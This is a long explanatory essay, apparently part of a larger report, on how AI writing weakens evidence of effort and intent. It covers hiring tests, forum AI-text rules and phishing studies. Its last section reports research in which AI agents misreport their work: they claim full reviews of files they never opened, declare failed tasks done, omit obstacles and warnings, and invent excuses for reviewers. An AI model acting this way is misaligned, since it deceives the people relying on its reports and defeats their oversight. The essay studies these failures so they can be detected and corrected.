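A wrong entry on Ghostty's public list could also hurt someone's standing with other projects, and the studies of admissions essays and press releases found that readers often mistake human writing for AI. Ghostty tells junior developers that it will help them if they don't use AI, so the strictest rule applies to the people who most need a first chance.

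Ruiz's own history gives some idea of what newcomers might lose under tldraw's rule. One of Ruiz's first large contributions to open source was a set of arrowheads for Excalidraw, another drawing program. The maintainers closed the first attempt because their policy required a discussion first, then accepted a second after several rounds of design work. Under Ghostty's rule, a newcomer could still do both the design work and the coding. At tldraw, a newcomer could do the design work, but someone on the team would write the code.

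### Anthropic's test for performance engineers

Open-source maintainers need good code, but an employer needs to know whether the person who sent it can produce more. Anthropic ran into this problem with a hiring test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the chips that train and run AI models. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, a January 2026 company post by the test's designer, Tristan Hume, describes how successive versions of the test failed as Claude improved.

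The original version, in use from early 2024, was a take-home task with a four-hour limit. Candidates got a simulated chip and a slow program to speed up, and their score was the number of clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) their improved program needed. Hume wanted conditions like those of the job, so candidates worked in their own editor with nobody watching, had time to build their own tools, and could use AI.

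About 1,000 people took the test, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance team. Hume says it predicted job performance well. For example, an early candidate who scored far above the rest soon found a way around a software fault that was blocking a launch. Several of the best engineers came straight from university with thin CVs. This evidence covers only people Anthropic hired, so it can't show how many good engineers the test turned away.

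Each new Claude model raised the score a candidate could get by giving it the whole task. The invented scores below (higher is better) assume that every candidate submits the better of their own work and Claude's.

| Candidate | Own work | If Claude alone gets 50 | If Claude alone gets 85 | If Claude alone gets 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 85 | 95 |
| B | 35 | 50 | 85 | 95 |
| C | 45 | 50 | 85 | 95 |
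| D | 70 | 70 | 85 | 95 |
| E | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly corresponds to the "50" column, because Hume estimated that more than half of candidates would have done better by delegating the whole test to it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 produced a better solution than almost any person had managed in four hours, which corresponds to the "85" column. The test still worked, because Anthropic hired only dozens of the 1,000 candidates and needed to identify only the best. Once Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best candidates too, Anthropic could no longer use the scores to tell candidates apart.

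After Opus 4, Hume made a second version of the test that started at the point where that model began to struggle. It had a two-hour limit and rewarded clever ideas more than debugging or writing a lot of code. This version remained useful for several months. Opus 4.5 then reached the pass mark in under an hour and stopped, concluding that the chip's memory speed made further progress impossible. Most people had stopped there too. When Hume told it what score was achievable, it found a way around that limit. After two hours it had matched the best human result, from someone who had made heavy use of Claude 4.

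Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and that since people still contributed so much at work, they should be able to stand out with AI available. Others suggested passing only candidates who clearly beat Claude. But people spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, while Claude starts work at once, so candidates might do best by just watching it.

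So Hume tried a harder problem from real work at Anthropic, which involved rearranging data in a chip's memory without causing delays. Claude Opus 4.5 found a shortcut that Hume hadn't thought of. After Hume closed it off, the model failed at first, but it solved the problem completely when Hume gave it more time to think. Hume attributes this to the great deal of writing Claude had seen about the problem, which engineers everywhere have struggled with.

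The replacement is a set of puzzles modelled on programming games. Candidates write very short programs using a tiny, awkward set of instructions, and the shortest program wins. Hume provides no debugging tools, so candidates must decide whether to build their own, which they can ask an AI to do. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues could beat it on the wider set.

Hume reports that scores match the quality of candidates' past work, but gives no figures. Using many small puzzles may also make the result depend less on luck than one long task did. But Hume was sorry to lose the realism, and wrote that it "may be a luxury we no longer have".

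Realistic tests are generally hard to make resistant to AI because a realistic task resembles work that many people have done and written about, and AI models learn from that writing. An unfamiliar puzzle avoids this problem, but it weakens the link in Kane's chain between a test score and the job. Hume says Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on hard debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct, and simplifying code that Claude wrote. A puzzle about tiny programs tests little of this work.

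A longer test might be both realistic and hard for AI, because with unlimited time the best human solution to the original task was still well ahead of Claude's. But candidates had already struggled to find time for a four-hour test, which delayed hiring by weeks. Hume's figures date from January 2026, and Anthropic has built stronger models since, so the puzzles and the long task may no longer be hard for AI. Elicit has had the same problem. Its *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes a new take-home test that Opus 4.5 solved almost at once, and calls this "the treadmill problem".

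### Judging the work or the person

curl can largely ignore who wrote a report, because a real flaw endangers its users whoever found it. In autumn 2026 the project fixed one of its worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a hostile server run its own code on a user's machine. An Anthropic employee had found it with the company's scanner. A policy of ignoring AI reports would have left it in place. Stenberg says that he doesn't care which tool a reporter used.

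Anthropic needs to know whether a job applicant wrote the program they submitted. Its simulator counts clock cycles exactly, so nobody can fake a fast program, but the count doesn't show whether the candidate or Claude wrote it. At curl, finding out whether a security report is true can take hours, but once the team knows, it hardly matters who wrote the report.

Maintainers start judging the people who submit work when checking the work takes too much time. After the low-quality AI reports of 2025, Stenberg thought that curl might eventually have to rely on reporters' reputations, including their conduct towards other projects. Ghostty already asks its maintainers to vouch for newcomers. Relying on reputation saves time, but it favours people who are already known, as it did on Freelancer.com when proposals lost their value as signals.

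An employer who wanted to judge only the work would have to pay applicants to do some, for example through the short paid trials that Galdin suggested for freelancers. A trial can last longer than two hours and include the debugging and design that puzzles leave out, but it is much harder to offer to 1,000 applicants.

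## AI-edited forum posts, phishing emails and the reading of intent

An employer who doubts a test score can pay the applicant for a few days' work and see how they do. Someone reading an online forum usually has only the post, and many posts report judgements or experiences that nobody else can check, so readers have to trust that the author meant what the post says. The recipient of an unexpected email needs to know whether the sender is trying to rob them. In both cases, the wording used to provide some evidence of the writer's intent.

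### LessWrong's rule

LessWrong is a discussion site for long essays, many of them about AI. Its first policy on AI writing, in 2025, required established users who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that the style rule had worked as a ban on AI text, and that they had enforced it "very inconsistently" on existing users.

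In March 2026 LessWrong replaced this with a rule that depends on who chose the words:

| Counts as AI output | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Text that an AI wrote | Text that a person wrote and an AI lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and an AI substantially edited | Text that a person wrote using facts or arguments they found with AI |
| Text that an AI wrote and a person then edited | Computer code |

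Authors may still publish AI output, but they must put it in a block that names the model. Software rejects a post if the text outside such blocks scores too high on an AI detector. The moderators extended this check from new users to everyone and lowered the score that triggers it.

The announcement's only explanation of "substantially" is "We'll know it when we see it." Oliver Habryka, one of the site's administrators, later put the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. That standard measures how much the AI changed, so it could be harsh on someone like Ines. If most of her sentences contain a grammar mistake, even fixing the grammar without changing any claim will alter several sentences in a row.

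### Posts as testimony

The moderators' reasoning draws on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT. If two people publish identical posts, one after months of research and the other after a single request to a chatbot, it isn't obvious why readers should care how each post was produced.

TsviBT answers that readers treat each statement as an assertion, which means that its author believes it, has decent reasons for it and will explain it on request. Readers remember who turned out to be right and trust that person more on the same subject next time. They also trace claims back to their origin. In one of the essay's examples, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve. David can find out that he has one source instead of two only by asking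 Carol and Bob how they know.

TsviBT also sees value in rough writing. A clumsy or even incorrect sentence from someone struggling with a new idea may still let a reader work out what they meant, and AI text loses that evidence.

The essay claims that AI text has no mind behind it, which many people dispute. The moderators' argument requires only that someone other than the author produced the text. They compare the problem to plagiarism, which steals credit and also misinforms readers about the author's beliefs. If a reader asks why the author is so sure of something, the answer may be that the author didn't write that sentence and isn't sure.

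TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens the more an author changes the AI's text, but LessWrong's rule counts text that began as an AI draft as AI output however much a person has edited it. To apply the argument to polishing, where the person wrote the draft, the moderators also need the premise that AI editing often changes what the author said without the author noticing.

### Edits that change the claim

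*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* offers evidence for the first half of that premise. It uses essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same first drafts, with instructions ranging from general improvement to fixing only grammar. They then converted every version into numbers that represent its meaning and compared how far each revision had moved from its draft. The students' revisions moved a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved further and in a common direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

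Style also affects these numbers, so some of the movement may not reflect a change of meaning. The models saw the expert's feedback too, which could have led them to change more than grammar. But in one published example the meaning clearly changed. A student argued that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, given the grammar instruction, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps". The essay still concluded that America wasn't ready, but the reason now contradicted that conclusion.

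The same researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. This is weaker evidence, because people chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm opinion may have relied on it most.

None of these studies measured whether authors notice such changes. *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything* describes one informal test. Its author, who knows a lot about AI chip smuggling, asked Claude Fable 5 for a paragraph introducing the subject and found eight faults in it. For example, Claude called the chips "compact", which is true, but smugglers usually move whole servers, which aren't. The author doubts a non-specialist would have spotted most of the faults.

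Claude wrote that paragraph from scratch, so the test is better evidence about generation than about polishing. But the essay's explanation covers both. The essay quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that "nodding along while reading" differs greatly from composing, because once a roughly suitable word is on the page, people tend to let it stand. The essay allows AI line edits if a person deliberately accepts or rejects each one. LessWrong's moderators similarly encourage authors to ask an AI for suggestions and then make the changes by hand.

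### Writers who stand by their text

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher whose posts are popular on LessWrong, objected that the rule seemed to cover careful use of AI. Nanda dictates a full rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of earlier writing and instructions to keep the same voice, and edits the result. Several of Nanda's widely read posts would apparently have needed the AI label, which Nanda expected readers to interpret as "slop which you should ignore". Rather than use the label, Nanda would have broken the rule or published on a personal blog.

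Nanda suggested a scale of AI involvement instead, or a statement that the author stands by the post as much as if they had written every word. The moderators rejected the scale because readers of a post labelled half AI-written can't tell which half the author wrote. Posts on the site often contain phrases such as "I was surprised by X", and if an AI supplied the phrase, the author may not have been surprised.

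The moderators replied that people are bad at judging whether they stand by AI text. They said new users submit slop every day with that assurance attached, and well-regarded users make the same mistake less often but still too often. For example, another commenter in the discussion, two-thirds of the way through a long series that Claude had tidied from dictation, saw no real difference from normal writing. The same person later found the tidied transcripts "basically useless" and rewrote everything by hand, though the explanation was that the dictation had lacked detail, not that Claude had distorted it.

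The moderators accommodated Nanda. Habryka said that transcription was a different use of AI that the rule wasn't meant to catch, and other moderators said that the posts looked fine and had scored zero on the site's detector. Authors in a similar position can ask for an exemption before they publish. This is a sensible outcome for Nanda, but it depends on a detector and the moderators' ability to recognize AI prose, and neither measures whether the author believes the post. An author who works the same way but has no record on the site is less likely to get the benefit of the doubt.

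Nanda's worry that readers will skip labelled text is plausible. The editor Justis Mills writes in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (2026) that signs of AI prose make him stop reading much faster than typos do. Stafiniak wrote a reply with Claude, *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (2026), which accepts that AI writing can go wrong but defends a careful form of it.

LessWrong tried to limit the stigma by marking AI text with subtle blocks, which had a slightly different font and the model's name at the top. Several readers complained that they couldn't tell where the AI text began and ended. A moderator replied that the aim was to let curious readers find out, and that an obtrusive block would discourage authors from using it. The two goals conflict, because a more visible label brings more stigma to the honest authors who use it.

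Some critics thought the rule targeted the wrong thing. One cared more about whether an AI had supplied the facts than about who wrote the sentences, and the rule exempts AI research. The moderators had promoted a post about solar storms whose research involved AI, and a reader then reported an expert's opinion that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". One moderator conceded that the post probably contained more errors than it should have, but thought its main argument was sound and that objections to the AI research missed the point. A label for AI wording wouldn't have warned anyone about those errors, which readers found by questioning the content.

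Willison (2026) decides where to use AI by the kind of statement, not the amount of editing. He writes anything on his blog that expresses an opinion or says "I" himself. He lets AI update software documentation but removes claims such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the AI has invented the reason. This rule keeps his opinions and stated reasons his own without anyone having to measure how heavily an AI edited a paragraph, though readers still have to trust that he follows it.

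### What the EA Forum learned from disclosure

The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first asked authors to declare AI writing at the top of their posts. The moderators describe this as a middle way between banning AI text and leaving it to readers' votes. One moderator said the policy was partly meant to make AI drafting slightly less attractive.

Self-reports of AI use were unreliable. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added disclosures anyway. This made some careful authors look more dependent on AI than they were, and readers complained about having to read the disclosures. Meanwhile, people who posted low-effort AI writing claimed to have edited it substantially and to endorse the result, which made some of them look more careful than they were. The forum gives no counts, so it isn't clear how common either problem was.

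Since 3 July 2026 the forum has scanned every new post with Pangram and either labelled it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or left it unlabelled. Authors no longer have to declare anything. They can see the label while drafting and ask the moderators to change it if they disagree. The moderators chose the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing go unlabelled, and detectors usually miss light grammar corrections anyway. Comments aren't labelled.

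Automatic labels remove the advantage that dishonest authors had over honest ones. They also let readers who dislike AI prose skip a post before reading half of it. But they don't settle the question that the testimony argument raises, because a post labelled "Mostly AI-written" might come from someone who checked every sentence or from someone who read none of them. An unlabelled post might repeat an AI's mistaken research in the author's own words. Because the label appears on drafts, an author could also keep rewording a post until the label disappears, without thinking any harder about the claims.

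Labels may matter less to readers than these arguments assume. In an experiment in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, each participant received a message from another player, with a disclosure that the writer had used AI, a disclosure that the writer hadn't, or no disclosure. The groups did not differ detectably in behaviour or stated trust, although the result for behaviour was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). A single message in a game is very different from an essay on a forum where many readers object to AI prose, but the result is a reason to doubt that a label always works as a warning.

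### Phishing and spelling mistakes

Phishers pose by email as someone the recipient trusts in order to get a click, a password or a payment. A 2021 postcard from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed misspelling and poor grammar among the signs of phishing. The *Secure Our World Phishing Tip Sheet* (2023) still listed poor writing, but with the note "less common". The sheet's other signs concern the message's purpose and source, such as urgent language, requests for financial information and a sender's address that doesn't match.

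A made-up example shows how much less useful the old advice could become. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 unexpected emails are fraudulent and 5% of the legitimate ones contain an obvious mistake.

| | If 60% of fraudulent emails contain a mistake | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an email with a mistake is fraudulent | 57% | 18% |
| Chance that a clean email is fraudulent | 4.5% | 9.5% |

In the first column, a clean email is reassuring because its chance of being fraudulent is less than half the overall 10%. In the second column, it is almost as likely to be fraudulent as the average email. A mistake is still a mild warning there, but about four in five of the people who make one are honest. Anyone who follows the 2021 advice under those conditions will trust fraudulent emails that are clean and suspect honest people with poor English.

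Controlled studies suggest that personal relevance matters more than wording. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) randomly sent 101 people one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked a link (*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*). In a much larger field study, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD and other institutions tested staff at a German university. Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) gives the sample as 7,741 employees, and the security firm Phishing Tackle reports the four click rates.

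| Study | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| | Written by human experts | 54% |
| | Written by AI | 54% |
| | Written by AI with human help | 56% |
| German university | Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| | Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| | Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| | Personalised by hand (about 100 recipients) | 24.2% |

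In the German study, AI wording alone made no useful difference to generic emails. Personalised emails did much better, and those that people wrote by hand did best. AI did make personalising cheaper, since it can tailor thousands of messages for what a few used to cost. Employers on Freelancer.com also valued tailoring to the job over good English.

The tie between experts and AI in the smaller study is uncertain because, with about 25 people in each group, the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. According to the preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each of its emails to the recipient. The volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which may be why they clicked far more often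 than the German staff.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier experiment at a university with about 9,000 staff, also found little difference overall between AI-written emails and ones by communications professionals. Similar shares of recipients opened the two kinds of email, clicked the links and entered data. None of these studies sent the same email with and without its spelling mistakes, so they don't show how much protection the mistakes gave.

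In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails that people had reported. Among 35 AI-written emails, suspicion was lower for the more personalised ones (a correlation of −0.49) and for those with more credible senders (−0.44). The review *SoK* (2025) points out that judgements like these don't show whether people would avoid doing what the attacker wants.

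Some studies test whether people can tell that an AI wrote a message. Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages* (2026) describes a pilot in which 25 volunteers each sorted twelve personalised texts, half written by GPT-4 and half by students, and were right about half the time. This is the wrong skill to test if the aim is to avoid fraud. AI authorship is weak evidence of fraud, because honest businesses use AI to write to their customers and criminals can write their own messages.

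Teaching people better signs may not help much either. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation, who were randomly assigned to receive training or not. The training cut the likelihood of clicking by only 2%, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. If people rarely act on the signs they learn, losing one sign matters less than the table of invented figures implies.

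### Questions, identity checks and accountability

Wording is evidence of intent only if the writer chose it and would have found it hard to choose differently. When a forum author lets an AI rewrite a paragraph, the first condition fails, because the tool may have written "hastened" where the author would have written "may have hastened". The second fails when a fraudster uses AI, because the tool makes honest-sounding prose easy to produce. The request in a message is harder to disguise, because a thief who wants a password still has to ask for it, however good the grammar.

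On a forum, readers can question the author. TsviBT wants to ask authors for examples, possibilities they considered and rejected, and the points they feel least sure about. Authors who don't understand their own posts have to go back to the chatbot for each answer, which takes longer. Because a chatbot can write the answers, this is a weaker test than the oral exams that universities use. But repeated questions can still reveal contradictions between an author's statements.

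Replying to a suspicious email with questions is useless, because any answer will come from whoever sent it. The recipient has to check the sender's identity another way, such as by calling the number printed on a bank card. The name and address can both be genuine in "lateral" phishing, which comes from inside an organisation, often from an account that an attacker has taken over. Calling the apparent sender would still expose the fraud.

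Accountability also depends on identity. After a bad post, readers can trust a forum author's next one less only if the author keeps the same name, and curl's bans failed because anyone could open a new account. LessWrong therefore holds a new user's first post to a higher standard, which takes some effort from honest newcomers and time from moderators. A phishing sender expects to disappear, so the prospect of losing their reputation doesn't deter them, and the recipient has to check the email before clicking.

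## What AI agents leave out of their final reports

Someone who gives a job to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools, knows that the final report came from the agent but often doesn't know how much of the job it did. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes asking an agent to set up some new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors and failed, but the agent told him the task was done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the computers, and when he asked the agent, it turned out to know that the script had failed.

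When people's work goes badly, their reports often contain hints of it. A colleague who read only a third of a pile of documents may write "skimmed the rest" or leave one section suspiciously thin. Agents describe good and bad work in the same confident prose. Ines and Callum wrote their own essays and used a tool to tidy them, but an agent both does the work and polishes the account of it. The closest thing to its rough draft is the log, the full record of its steps, which is usually too long to read casually.

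### Files that agents never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They define overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own log shows it didn't do. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its work.

They built five reviewing jobs and planted defects in the files:

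| Job | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4, including stored card numbers that the service hands back in full |
| Review infrastructure settings | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4, including a check that covers only the first account in a batch |
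| Check mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 wrong steps |
| Plan a software team's next few weeks of work | 519 | 3, including a nightly backup that fails while reporting success |

The agents could have read everything, because even the longest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the main models. Before the test, the researchers confirmed that a model given only the relevant files found each defect and reported nothing once they removed it.

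Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code. Each agent had instructions to explain what its review had covered. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it reached the agent. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
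| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| It skipped files and said so | 152 | 77% |

Smyth and colleagues count the second and third rows as misleading. Together they make up 80% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and wrote that it had read all of them in full. Other reports misled without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents.

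A reader learns little from a report that mentions no gaps. In 988 runs, the agent either opened every file or didn't mention the ones it skipped, and it had skipped some in 622 of those (63%). That is only slightly below the 68% rate across all runs.

An admission is much better evidence, but the agents that made one missed the most defects, partly because admissions were most common in the proof-checking job, where defects were hardest to find. Ranking these agents only by defects found would put the most candid reports last.

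The mix of jobs also affects the comparison between agents that overclaimed and those that opened everything, so skipped files don't explain the whole gap between 58% and 32%. But they clearly matter, because agents reported 83% of the defects whose lines they had read in full and only 2% of the others. Because of the false claim, the one person who could have asked for another look doesn't know that some files went unread.

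In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents or forbade it. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, and the researchers conclude that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. But the same figures imply that misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, so a user would still be better off.

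The 67.9% figure shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general, because the researchers adjusted the jobs while testing them on a Claude Opus model and found that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An AI model also judged whether each incomplete report was misleading, though it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of those runs.

### Real work and unsupported conclusions

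In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use through SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers had agreed to log publicly. They first examined 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
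| Misreported observations | 13% | It reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12% | It blamed one component for silent audio without testing that component separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | It reported a fix as live and healthy when the healthy version was an older one |

Some claims belong to more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares also depend on which problems users noticed and agents conceded, and a wrong explanation may be harder to notice than a feature that doesn't work.

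Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung in the real program. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the test result, mentioned the stand-in, and said that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program. Leaving out the stand-in makes the report shorter and sound more confident, much as polishing changed Ines's "may have hastened" to "hastened".

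To estimate how common the problem is, they took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen sessions. Of the 435 reports they could use, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. These developers were early adopters working on public code, so the rate inside companies could differ.

When users objected, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and under six minutes. Users who don't object may build on the false claim.

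Yang and colleagues also tested whether an AI model could check the claims against the log. In one test, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and logs and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. In the other, a tool called FaithDetector made it check each claim using what the researchers had learned about the four types. The published accuracy rates imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. The model caught 289 of them and raised 78 false alarms when simply asked, compared with 421 caught and 42 false alarms when it used FaithDetector.

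The researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. Some of the detector's false alarms came from being too strict. For example, it flagged an agent's statement that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file, even though the installation had succeeded and normally creates it. Both methods needed the log, which a developer reading only the summary doesn't see.

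### Warnings lost on the way to the summary

Agents can also report a number correctly but leave out the reason nobody should rely on it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this in factory quality control, where engineers have to establish that a gauge is reliable and a process is stable before they run certain analyses. Its 97 tasks include pairs that pose the same decision with different data, so that in one task the check passes and the agent should go on, while in the other it fails and the agent should stop or change course.

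Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% of the time when it failed. The automatic scoring gives no credit to an agent that runs a forbidden analysis, even if it warns the reader not to use the result. So three certified quality experts read the reports at 60 of these decision points, covering 11 of the 13 models, without knowing which agent had written each report.

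Based on the experts' verdicts, reports relied on invalid evidence at an estimated 47% of the failed checks, with a margin of error from 31% to 61%. In the sample, agents had taken a forbidden step at 32 failed checks. Their reports relied on the invalid evidence in 17 of these cases, and in the other 15 the agents withheld the result or used an acceptable alternative. About half of the agents that went wrong in the analysis therefore still gave a sound account, and a reader who had only the log could have judged them too harshly.

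Peng and colleagues later traced individual results through the reports with help from an AI tool, but without new independent human review. One agent calculated how well an unstable process met its specifications, got an index of 0.60, and warned against treating the data as a single process. In the project summary, it gave the same 0.60 as a measure of long-term performance, without the warning. A manager who read only the summary would take the number at face value.

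The proof-checking job is an even closer parallel to polishing. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one of the faulty proofs, the model approved it in some runs. In those reports it had restated the wrong step in its correct form, without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A copy-editor who silently fixed the mistake would be helping the author, but a reviewer who does so hides the error they were asked to find.

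None of these studies tested people on the same jobs, so they can't show that agents report less honestly than humans do. People skip checks too. Peng and colleagues found that only 16 of 63 gauge studies from real improvement projects had applied one of the standard criteria.

### Newer models and unmentioned obstacles

More capable models don't necessarily report obstacles better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

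OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that the models could often recognise and mention an obstacle, but didn't do so by default. The remedy is easy to apply, but it helps only people whose software includes the instructions.

### Carelessness, habit or deception

Like a marker, a developer deciding whether to accept an agent's work can largely ignore whether it left something out on purpose, but someone trying to correct the agent needs to know why it did. Better record-keeping would fix carelessness, while a habit learned in training needs different training. If the agent is trying to deceive people, its answers to questions about its work may also be unreliable.

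An agent might lose track of what it has done. After hundreds of steps, it may assume that it opened every file on a list because it saw the list. The restated proofs fit this explanation, since a model that recognises a familiar argument may fill in the steps it expects. But carelessness should also produce mistakes that make the agent's work look worse. When the quality experts read reports from 20 decisions where the check had passed, they found six that claimed more than the evidence supported and one that left out a conclusion the evidence supported. The sample is small, but most of these errors made the work look better.

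Greenblatt offers a second reason to doubt that agents just forget. When he asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically told him at once that it hadn't, so the information was available but the agent hadn't volunteered it. However, a question like this can suggest that something is wrong. He once asked an agent to look for issues, and it kept asking him where the issue was, although there was none. A fair test would ask the same question of agents that had finished the job and count how many wrongly said they hadn't.

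His own explanation is what he calls apparent-success-seeking. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the grader can't easily check the work, an agent that skips the hard part and writes a confident summary may score better than one that admits the gap. He suspects this behaviour is mostly a jumble of habits and motivated reasoning, not a plan to mislead. His evidence comes from long, difficult tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are now old models, and he accepts that some of what he saw may be due to a lack of ability.

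Smyth and colleagues describe two ways in which training could produce the habit:

- The grader may have rewarded false claims because it couldn't tell them from true ones. In that case, companies need graders that can see the log.
- The training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so nothing taught them to care about the difference. In that case, companies need harder tasks, including some that agents can't finish.

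OpenAI has tried something like the second remedy. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough. But their figures don't measure how much the training helped, because nobody tested the same models without it.

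The evidence for deliberate deception is weaker. Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously intentional lie. The closest case involved a safeguard he built, which let an agent stop only after declaring the task and a checklist complete. Agents sometimes declared this when it was untrue. They also made up excuses to AI reviewers for unfinished work, such as nonexistent time limits, but responded much more readily when a human hinted that something was missing.

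Two readers who replied to his post broadly agreed with him. One described similar behaviour in AI Village, a project in which groups of agents work on shared goals. Agents there had "solved" a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as completed. The other asked about efforts to automate alignment research, and expected to find a lot of cheating there along with real progress. Neither reply shows what the agents intended.

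Greenblatt says he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest", but adds that traits which go together in people needn't go together in AI. A person who opened one proof out of 240 and claimed to have read them all would know the claim was false, and their manager would stop trusting them on other subjects too. Forum readers make the same kind of inference when they treat a post as its author's testimony. A false claim from an agent is good evidence that its next report needs checking, but much weaker evidence about its goals.

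### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest experiment would be to give an agent, just before it writes its report, an automatic list of the files it has opened. If false claims of complete coverage then disappeared, the best explanation would be that the agent had been losing track of what it had opened. If they continued, the agent would be misreporting information it had just been given.

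Researchers could also tell some agents that the reader will compare the report with the log. A careless agent shouldn't make more accurate claims unless the warning also makes it check its work. A deceptive agent should make more accurate claims, and so might one that had only learned which claims graders can check. Follow-up questions would help separate those two. An agent with a habit of writing confident summaries would probably admit the gap when asked, as Greenblatt's agents did. A deceptive agent would have a reason to defend the claim and invent details to support it.

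The most direct test of the training explanation would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, showing the grader only the final report for one copy and both the report and the log for the other. Smyth and colleagues did not study the effect of training pressure, and a company with its own models is best placed to run the experiment.

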